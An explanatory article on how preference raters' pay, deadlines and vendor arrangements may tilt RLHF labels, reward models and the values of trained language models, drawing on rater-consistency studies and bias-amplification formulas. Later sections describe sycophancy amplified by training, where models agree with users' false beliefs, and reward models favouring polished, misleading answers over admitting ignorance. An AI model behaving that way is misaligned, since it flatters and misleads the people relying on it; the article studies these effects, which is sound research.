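# Preference raters' working conditions and the values language models learn

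## What preference raters do and how their choices train a model

Companies pay preference raters to compare or score the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A preference label is a record that a rater judged one answer to a prompt better than another. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and train the model to produce the kind of answer raters chose, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most raters are contractors. Some earn an hourly wage and others a piece rate, a fixed sum for each accepted task, and many work under time limits on projects that can end suddenly. One worry is that these conditions change which answers raters choose, and therefore how the finished model answers everyone who uses it.

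### One rating task

A rater might ask an assistant what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. In one answer, the assistant quotes $317 for October 8th. In another, it explains that it cannot look up live fares, suggests a search engine and guesses a few hundred dollars. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces both answers from the instructions that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave its raters. Anthropic told them never to reward the $317 answer, since the assistant had no way of knowing the fare. The second answer puts the distance at roughly two thousand miles, more than twice the real figure, but a rater would have to stop and look it up to notice.

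The rater clicks one of a row of buttons, which range from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The conversation then continues from the chosen answer, and a new pair of answers appears. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

Other projects ask raters to do more. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents from a current OpenAI project in which a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several candidate answers in writing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows a busier rating page from an earlier OpenAI project. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, and ranked all the answers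 from best to worst, while a counter on the page showed the total time.

### From the choice to the trained model

RLHF runs in three stages. OpenAI's earlier project to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT is a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues report the quantities involved.

First, people write examples for the model to imitate. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3 on good answers that the company's contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The later steps start from the resulting model.

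In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt could yield 6 to 36 preference labels, minus any ties. The researchers then trained a reward model on the labels. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score.

The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

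P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference. Suppose the reward model gives the candid answer about flights a score of 1.5 and the $317 answer a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose the candid answer 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would mean 88%, and equal scores 50%. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing.

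For each label, the training program adjusts the scores to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had assigned to the rater's actual choice. When the candid answer scores 1 point higher than the $317 answer, a rater who picks the candid answer pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and a rater who picks the $317 answer pulls them together with a force of 0.73. These forces balance when 73 raters in 100 choose the candid answer, so given enough labels, the gap between the two scores reflects how the raters divided. If haste changed that division to 50–50, the gap would close. At 27–73, it would become −1, and the answer with the invented fare would earn the higher score.

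Real reward models come close to this. For reward models trained only on helpfulness labels, Bai and colleagues found that predicted and observed choices matched very well on comparisons held back from training.

Much of what the rater did is lost by this point. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons in which a rater had marked the weakest preference and counted all the others equally, so among the others, a choice made after ten minutes of checking has the same weight as a ten-second guess.

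In the third stage the raters drop out altogether. The starting model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to raise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such rounds on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. A model that chased the score alone could wander into odd text, unlike anything the reward model saw during fitting, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, maximised

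R = r(answer) − β · log [ p_trained(answer) / p_start(answer) ]

where the two p's are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the price of drift. With their β of 0.05, an answer that training has made ten times likelier loses about 0.12 points. The larger of their two final models had an average log ratio of 14, hence an average penalty of 0.7. The penalty falls on every departure from the starting model, good or bad. It can limit how far a tilt in the labels travels, but it has no way to single the tilt out.

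A fairly small number of labels can have a large effect. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those from a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", by which they meant mostly their raters and themselves.

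### How the first large projects hired and paid

That group had about 40 people, and the other early projects used similarly small groups. The table shows how three of the projects recruited and paid raters. It also gives each project's agreement rate, which is the share of comparisons where two people choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Project | Recruitment and pay | Agreement rate |
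|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge; hourly wage | Rater with researcher 77%; researcher with researcher 73%; rater with rater 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Upwork and Scale AI; 17 of 19 survey respondents called the pay fair | Rater with rater 72.6%; among raters who supplied no training data 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paid by the task; Upwork, paid by the hour | Rater with researcher about 63% |

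Stiennon and colleagues, who trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, paid raters the same hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished. New raters went through paid training and stayed on only if they met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers. After that, they had a good deal of contact with the researchers through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. The researchers also fired the weakest performers.

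For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened candidates on how well they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and replied to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers. The raters who answered a voluntary survey were most often Filipino, Bangladeshi or American. None of the 19 respondents called the pay unfair, but they made up less than half the team, and people with grievances may have kept quiet.

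Anthropic began with experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It settled on a group of around 30, half from Mechanical Turk and half from the freelancing site Upwork, and tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage. It chose people who wrote well, guessing that they would also be good judges, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of a week's comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to those workers taking on more work and partly to their being paid by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations.

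The agreement rates in the table are hard to compare because they come from different pairs of people judging different material. Bai and colleagues called their own 63% poor. They had not filtered raters by agreement, and when they tried having raters review one another, people who raised harder subjects got lower scores, so a filter would have penalised them for doing so. At OpenAI, raters who had skipped the screening test agreed with one another more often than those who had passed it. In the summarisation project, agreement ran from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on the easiest, and two researchers who discussed a comparison reached about 95%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from close calls and a lack of discussion.

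Stiennon and colleagues also found that they could reduce scattered mistakes by taking the majority choice of three raters, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They mostly collected one label per comparison instead, so that they could cover more comparisons. Neither a majority vote nor a high agreement rate guards against a bias that all three raters share, since three tired people who all pick the longer answer will agree with one another.

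### Developers, vendors and raters in 2026

In those projects, the researchers spoke to their raters directly. In 2026, model developers commonly work with raters through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages the raters for them. bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these vendors, and OpenAI and Meta among the developers they serve.

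In rough outline, a developer orders a certain kind of data from a vendor. The vendor recruits people, often through a video interview conducted by software, has them sign a contract and install monitoring software, and adds them to a chat channel for a code-named project. Tasks arrive in batches, and other contractors review the results before they go to the developer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网 whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the raters' side, drawing on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client". One woman was assigned to score a chatbot's conversations for tone and for how well it followed instructions, but nobody told her whose chatbot it was. The users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

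Mercor alone hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with university degrees, and Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court. These are marketing claims, and a list of credentialed people doesn't show who did a given batch of ratings.

The work has spread from generalists, who judge everyday answers, to people whom vendors hire for their professional expertise. Mint reports offers of up to $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for poets and $250 for dermatologists. The video editor's projects turned out to include rating generated clips. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford and now grades medical answers through Mercor. It also cites an analyst's estimate of at least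 $17 billion for the size of the business. Pay already varied widely before the present boom. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), a doctoral student describes earning $100 an hour for writing hard reasoning questions for OpenAI, after reading reports of contractors elsewhere earning $1 to $2. He concluded that the trade has layers, with badly paid workers at the bottom handling graphic material.

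### What developers use raters for now

Raters still compare and score whole answers as part of their job. The documents that Cox describes show hundreds of contractors doing this for OpenAI, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Ordinary users provide labels as well as paid raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that these clicks train later reward models.

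Much of the newer work centres on rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for scoring answers to a particular task or prompt. Chiao and other experts at Mercor write rubrics after consulting colleagues in the same field, then grade answers against them. According to 凤凰网, developers pay professionals to write rubrics because software can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Other jobs have grown up around the rubrics. Some workers grade other people's rubrics, some write an ideal answer to match, and some write out the reasoning behind that answer step by step. Others look for requests that make the model fail.

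Raters also judge safety. Anthropic's early raters tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model and marked the more harmful of two answers. OpenAI's current instructions tell reviewers to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns. Model judges, which are language models used in place of raters, now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model to judge harmlessness.

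Finally, raters test finished models. The 85% preference for InstructGPT came from raters. Ouyang and colleagues sensibly repeated the test with people who had supplied no training data and got similar results, but they recruited those people through the same vendors. If both groups shared a bias, a model that had learned it would score higher on the test.

How much of each kind of work goes into any current model is mostly secret. One Mercor agreement lets workers say little more than that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers afraid of dismissal invent second code names for their projects before discussing them online. Someone who does not know the client cannot tell whether a batch of ratings trained a reward model, tested a finished system or went unused. This secrecy leaves a gap in the evidence. The papers of 2020 and 2022 describe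 hiring, pay and labels together, for small groups in close contact with researchers. The accounts from 2026 describe harsher and much larger operations, but not how the work affected any model.

### The claim, link by link

The claim that raters' working conditions shape a model's values joins four statements. Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

1. Conditions change ratings. Raters would choose differently if they had more time, other pay, clearer instructions or a safer job. That pay by the task made Anthropic's raters quicker is evidence about their speed, and leaves open whether they chose differently.

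2. The change has a direction. Hurried raters may simply make random errors, mistakes that favour no kind of answer. Over many labels these shrink the gaps between scores without reordering the answers. A shared bias, a tilt in the same direction across many ratings, stays however many labels a developer buys. Bai and colleagues noticed one candidate: their raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, though, and the observation does not tie the habit to pay or deadlines.

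3. The reward model absorbs the change. It has to score answers that no rater saw, and in generalising it may exaggerate a tilt, weaken it or attach it to some neighbouring feature such as length. The worst confident errors of Anthropic's reward model favoured polished but misleading answers over a plain admission of ignorance. That is what an absorbed bias would look like. It may also have a duller cause, since people had written the worst of those test answers by hand, and the reward model had only ever trained on text from models.

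4. The trained model shows it. The tilt has to survive the penalty for drift, and whatever other training the developer applies, and come out as a learned value: a stable tendency to favour one kind of answer where reasonable people would differ. An invented air fare is only a mistake. A model that regularly sided with confident advice over cautious advice, on questions with no correct answer, would have a learned value in this sense.

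## When a rating expresses a value and when it does not

RLHF assumes that a rater who picks an answer prefers it. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) breaks this into three assumptions: each rater holds a preference between the answers, the rating task captures it, and pooling many raters' choices recovers the right result when they disagree. Other researchers already dispute the third, because people with different values can disagree without anyone being mistaken. The paper questions the first two. If a rater had no preference, something else determined the choice, which could include the rater's pay or time pressure.

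### Opinions made up for the interviewer

Survey researchers met this problem in the 1960s. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared the political opinions that the same Americans gave in repeated interviews. On some issues their answers changed so much over two and four years that they seemed to respond almost at random, according to the biographical entry *Philip Converse*. He later called such answers non-attitudes, meaning responses from people who hold no view on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues, citing the survey researcher Krosnick, attribute these answers to people's desire to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Krosnick also found that answers shift dramatically once a survey offers "don't know" as an option. Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, mention people who gave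 pollsters opinions on policies that did not exist.

A preference rater has another reason to answer even without a clear preference, because the next task appears only after a click. Anthropic's early practice of dropping the weakest preferences partly corrected for this, though perhaps not intentionally.

A second line of research concerns people who do have something to express but work out what it is while answering. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed studies in which two ways of asking produced different rankings when they should have produced the same one. For example, someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher number. These reversals are systematic, which complicates RLHF because some projects ask raters to choose and others ask them to score. Preferences also shift while people are deciding. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that these shifts had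 faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

Political scientists still argue over what unstable answers mean. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* describes two possible explanations, that citizens lack real opinions or that researchers' flawed questions hide the opinions they do have. A developer has to make the same choice about unstable ratings, because the remedy is to discard the response if the rater has no real opinion and to rewrite the task if the task is flawed.

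### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. Most of their examples come from PRISM, a public set of scored chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Participants typed their own prompts, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. They had no guideline on what made an answer good.

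The first kind of rating that does not express a value is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no settled opinion. One participant typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored that same reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules on burying a geocache 89 and later 15.

A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. When a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, the chatbot answered that it had no strong opinion. The same person scored this reply 87 one time and 54 another. The reply could be read as balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the person read it differently each time.

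A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the rating process. One rater gave a chatbot response that only repeated the user's question 1 point the first time and 47 the second, presumably without reading it the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues also count misunderstandings of the criterion as artefacts. Two raters with the same values can disagree about an answer if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Each may be consistent, so asking them to rate the answer again will not expose the misunderstanding.

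A genuine preference reflects a view the rater holds. It should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, fit the rater's related opinions, and predict the rater's other choices. The only example from PRISM is shaky because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only inconsistent ratings. A chatbot agreed with a user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the user gave the same reply scores of 63 and 85. The researchers interpreted the scores as a real view that had not yet settled.

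### Scoring the same answer twice

To find inconsistent ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs in which the same person had scored closely similar material. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which they put at roughly one standard deviation of a rater's own shifts. They found 136 inconsistent pairs (19.9%), with an average gap of 34 points. In an appendix, they report a rate of 54.9% from a much larger pool of pairs.

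Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65 of those. The other 70 pairs had two different answers to the same prompt, and a careful rater might well score a good answer 30 points above a poor one.

Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the cases where the prompt, answer and model were the same. This left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. They classified each by judgment, considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such an exchange.

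| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to write or produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
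| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases. That figure does not measure how common they are in PRISM as a whole, because Ghafouri and colleagues left out every repeat that received steady scores. The clear link between content and kind of response, which they regard as evidence for their scheme, comes partly from their method, since they classed greetings as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference about a greeting. Only four of the cases concerned ethics or politics, the topics where a learned value would matter most.

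The setting may also explain some of the change in scores. A greeting could score lower beside three warmer ones than beside three clumsy ones. Raters couldn't see the numbers, so they had no easy way to reproduce an earlier score, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise. A change in scores doesn't always change a preference label. Someone who marks every answer 20 points lower on a bad morning still ranks them in the same order, so the drop would not affect a reward model that learns from comparisons.

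### The same request in different words

The second analysis uses harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 Americans to score 150 user prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top. Raters earned $15 an hour and took a median of 65 minutes, which leaves at most 26 seconds per prompt. They saw no answers to the prompts, so their scores are not preference labels, but judging harm resembles the safety work that preference raters do.

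No rater scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven usable pairs. In every pair, some raters gave the two prompts scores at least 15 points apart, and 91 of the 100 raters did this at least once. In four of the pairs, however, the prompts asked for different things and one was worse than the other, so a gap could be reasonable. In those pairs, a higher score for the milder prompt is a clearer sign of a mistake. Raters scored it more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%). One rater gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

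In the remaining three pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two requests equivalent, but raters scored them more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of 281 cases. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to a pair of requests about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The first request was about overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, and the second was about "manipulating boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown.

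The averages reveal more than this extreme case. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software received average scores of 48 and 49, even though 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points. Their changes went in both directions and cancelled out, as random errors do. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group as a whole, as a shared bias would.

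However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and there were only three pairs. A prompt about ignoring alarms might suggest sabotage, while one about maximising power output might suggest reckless engineering. A rater could have a reason to score them differently, though hardly by 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using reworded prompts, and two of them (about 13%) changed their scores by 15 points or more.

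### Steadier raters and harsher verdicts

Unstable ratings would do less damage if they merely added noise. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to find out whether they also tilt the group's verdict. For this they needed a score for each rater, and they based it on how widely the rater's harm scores varied within a theme such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores

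Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, which gives a variance of 400. If random sets of five from all her scores have an average variance of 800, her ratio is 0.5, meaning her privacy scores have half the variance expected by chance. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much her scores varied.

Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than raters above it. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes a group's ratings more lenient.

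The ratio is a strange measure of inconsistency, though. It compares a rater's scores for different prompts, which Li and colleagues chose to range from harmless to plainly dangerous. A rater who distinguishes an innocent question about self-harm from a dangerous one will have widely spread scores on that theme, while a rater who condemns every mention of self-harm will appear consistent. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between raters who draw distinctions and raters who disapprove of whole topics.

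Ghafouri and colleagues next simulated a developer with a small budget. They drew five raters at a time for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to their main text, filtering out the less steady raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when they kept only the steadier half of raters, and 11 (7%) changed when they kept only the other half. These total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to add the results of two opposite filters. They also didn't test a random half for comparison, and a prompt that divides raters almost evenly could flip after any change in the group.

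Even 17 altered verdicts would matter to a developer that uses these ratings to decide what a model should refuse. But the new verdicts may not be better. The less steady raters were also more lenient, so removing them makes the group stricter, and some of them may simply have disagreed with the majority. Li and colleagues built their dataset to preserve this kind of disagreement. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's ratio, which suggests that the filter would not remove an entire social group, though it could still remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtered ratings produce a better reward model, which they call an open question.

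### Boredom as a rival explanation

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for the large swings in ratings. PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks, they note, and those who remained gave sensible scores to unambiguous prompts. They also point out that the large swings depended on content. Random clicking would have produced them on any pair, but only 5% of raters moved by more than 30 points on a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% on the reactor pair.

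This rules out raters who never read anything, but not lapses in attention. At least two of the checks were trick questions in a questionnaire that raters completed before they saw the first prompt, and a rater could pass those and still skim the hundredth prompt. Skimming would also do the most harm on technical prompts, which take effort to read, and very little on an obviously innocent question. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed the 47 points for a parroted question to careless reading. Inattention and having no opinion may often go together, since someone with no view on reactor chemistry has little reason to read slowly.

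### What a repeated question can catch

Test-retest consistency, the share of repeated tasks on which a rater gives the same answer again, offers a cheap check. If a rater has a settled view on a share s of comparisons and tosses a mental coin on the others, the expected consistency is

s + (1 − s)/2

so a rater who repeats 80% of her choices would have a settled view on 60% of them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of tasks, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents a rating, a 5% repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Twenty tasks may be too short a gap when the tasks are quick. At the pace of the PluriHarms raters they would take less than nine minutes, and Simon and colleagues allowed up to 15 for preferences to return to where they began.

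The formula assumes that raters without a view guess, but many will use a shortcut instead. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent when comparisons are repeated, without reading either answer. Repeating comparisons can therefore reveal guessing but not a habit like this, even if a whole workforce has adopted it to save time.

### How much room working conditions have

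Pay, haste and wording probably have the most influence where raters have no settled view. If 80 of 100 raters firmly prefer a cautious answer to a confident one, the cautious answer wins whatever the other 20 do. If only 30 firmly prefer it and the other 70 guess, it still wins, by about 65 to 35. But if a deadline leads all 70 to choose the confident answer, perhaps because it is quicker to judge, the cautious answer loses by 70 to 30.

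The numbers are invented, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test the idea. They warn that time pressure encourages superficial judgments, and they advise developers to set realistic time limits, avoid pay schemes that penalise careful work, and offer an "unsure" button. They based this advice on earlier research and on problems they noticed in the data. They have direct but limited evidence on wording, and they did not compare rates of pay or deadlines. The raters in PRISM and PluriHarms were volunteers in academic studies, paid £9 and $15 an hour respectively, and many of them still gave unstable scores. Ratings can evidently be unstable without poor working conditions, and neither dataset can show how much worse poor conditions would make them.

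## How a bias in the ratings passes into the model

If raters share a habit, it can reverse the majority preference between two responses, while guessing would only narrow it, as in the invented example of the deadline. The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to calculate how the habit and the guessing each change the reward model's scores.

### Coin flips and habits

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat careless ratings as coin tosses. Say that careful raters would choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that 30% of all ratings are coin flips. The recorded share is then

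0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The better answer still scores higher, because coin flips move every share towards one half but never past it.

Suppose that careful raters prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, padded one 60% of the time, but 30% of all ratings go to the longer answer regardless of quality. The short answer's recorded share is then 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. In log-odds, its lead of 0.41 becomes a deficit of 0.32, so the reward model learns to score the padded answer higher.

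| Careful raters who prefer the short answer | Recorded share if 30% of ratings are coin flips | Recorded share if 30% of ratings go to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% | 38.5% |
| 60% | 57% | 42% |
| 70% | 64% | 49% |
| 80% | 71% | 56% |
| 90% | 78% | 63% |

A habit of picking the longer answer reverses the majority preference more easily when careful raters are closely split. If they favour the short answer by 60 to 40, the majority reverses once habit decides more than a sixth of the ratings. If they favour it by 80 to 20, that takes more than three-eighths.

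Counting mistakes would not reveal the difference between the two workforces. When the longer answer is better, the habit of favoring length raises the share of correct choices from 60% to 72%. If long and short answers are better equally often, both the raters with the habit and the coin-flippers choose the better answer 57% of the time overall. A developer who checked both workforces against an expert would rate them equally good, although most of the coin-flippers' labels favor the better answer in every pair, while most of the other raters' labels favor the worse answer in half of the pairs.

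### Following a small shift through training

Few raters would pick the longer answer every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect a much weaker bias could have. They hypothesise that strained raters come to favour validating answers, but the calculation applies to any pressure that shifts choices in one direction.

It begins with the labels. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would normally prefer answer A to answer B, f the fraction of labels that people give under the pressure, and δ the change in preference that the pressure causes. The recorded share is

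p = p₀ + f × δ

If the pressure affects 20% of labels and shifts the share favoring one option by 15 percentage points among them, the share across the whole dataset shifts by 3 points, and an even split becomes 53 to 47.

The reward model then fits its scores to the new 53–47 split. Two answers that should have tied now differ by 0.12 points, the natural logarithm of 0.53/0.47.

Optimisation turns the score gap into behaviour. If training reached the ideal balance between a high score and the penalty for drift, the odds of A over B would be multiplied by

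e^(change in score gap / β)

where β is the price of drift, as before. At a β of 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3 times. A model that had given the two answers equally often would now give A 77% of the time. At the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used for their summaries, the odds would rise elevenfold and A's share would reach 92%.

The formula turns a three-point tilt in the labels into 27 points or more in the output because it magnifies every difference in score, including the ones developers want. The 80–20 preference in the first example has a gap of 1.39, which at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about a million. A tilt of 0.12 is negligible beside that gap, but it matters when two answers otherwise score almost the same, as may often happen on questions where reasonable people differ.

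Real training can also stop well short of the ideal balance, and a reward model that fits thousands of pairs at once won't match each one exactly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their parameters illustrative and have no measurement of f or δ from preference raters, so the calculation shows that a small shift could matter, but not that one exists.

### A thousand raters who count as 48

A larger workforce dilutes the bias only if the affected raters make up a smaller fraction of it, because f × δ depends on that fraction, f, and not on the total number of raters.

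Large workforces also contain less independent information than their numbers suggest. People in one team share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of tasks, so their choices may resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow a formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their choices are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical choices. Dividing the total number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would supply the same information. For clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters supply as much information as about 48 independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the equivalent is about 25.

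Clustering does not change the average shift, but it changes how far any one project may fall from that average. If 20 per cent of labels move by 15 points, the average shift is 3 points, whether the affected raters share an office or live on different continents. When 1,000 independent raters each give one label on an evenly balanced comparison, chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 points. With 48 raters, chance moves it by about 7 points, and an auditor looking for a 3-point shift would probably miss it.

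The developer trains on one set of labels, not on the average of many possible sets, so a 7-point difference caused by chance in who was recruited enters the reward model just as a real bias would.

The formula assumes clusters of equal size, and this example also assumes one label per rater, though real raters label many comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured ρ among preference raters.

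### When optimisation strengthens a tilt

The third step of that calculation draws on Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who asked when training against a reward model makes a behaviour more common. They studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that agree with the user. Under ideal training, that share changes by

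p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / m_all

where each m is the average of e^(score/β), taken over the answers that agree, the answers that correct the user, or all answers.

The difference between the two averages determines the direction. When optimisation is light, comparing the groups' ordinary average scores is enough to predict it. Heavy optimisation can reverse the result if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores, because the exponential gives far more weight to the highest scores.

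The factor p(1 − p) limits the size of the change. If every agreeing answer has an advantage of 0.12 and β is 0.1, as before, a model that agreed half the time moves to 77%, while one that agreed 2% of the time moves only to about 6%. A bias in the ratings therefore has the most effect where the starting model already often produces both agreeing and disagreeing answers.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the score advantage back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the advantage depends on the average log-odds of those choices, which can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if 55% of raters favour the agreeing answer in each of nine comparisons and only 5% do in a tenth, agreement wins nine of the ten. But the raters' strong preference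 in the tenth outweighs their slight preference in the others, so the average log-odds is −0.11 and the reward model favours correction.

In one experiment, researchers used factual questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model with "Are you sure?". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

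The tilt in the scores predicted which way behaviour would move, and on most prompts behaviour moved towards the truth. The experiment doesn't show how the tilt got into the scores, because Shapira and colleagues used finished reward models and did not alter any rater's choices. They conjecture that a rater who writes the prompt and then judges the answers may share the misconception in the prompt and reward the model for repeating it. Anthropic's early raters judged answers in conversations they had written themselves. Having someone else compare the answers might weaken the effect, but nobody has tested this yet.

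### Spoiling labels on purpose

Other researchers have altered preference labels and measured the damage directly. In an early study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, corrupted between 5 and 50% of them, and trained a smaller language model on the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model itself to make chosen answers more likely than rejected ones, without training a separate reward model. The researchers then counted how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

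Up to about 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Beyond 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% wrong labels, and training made it worse only at 50%, where the labels were random.

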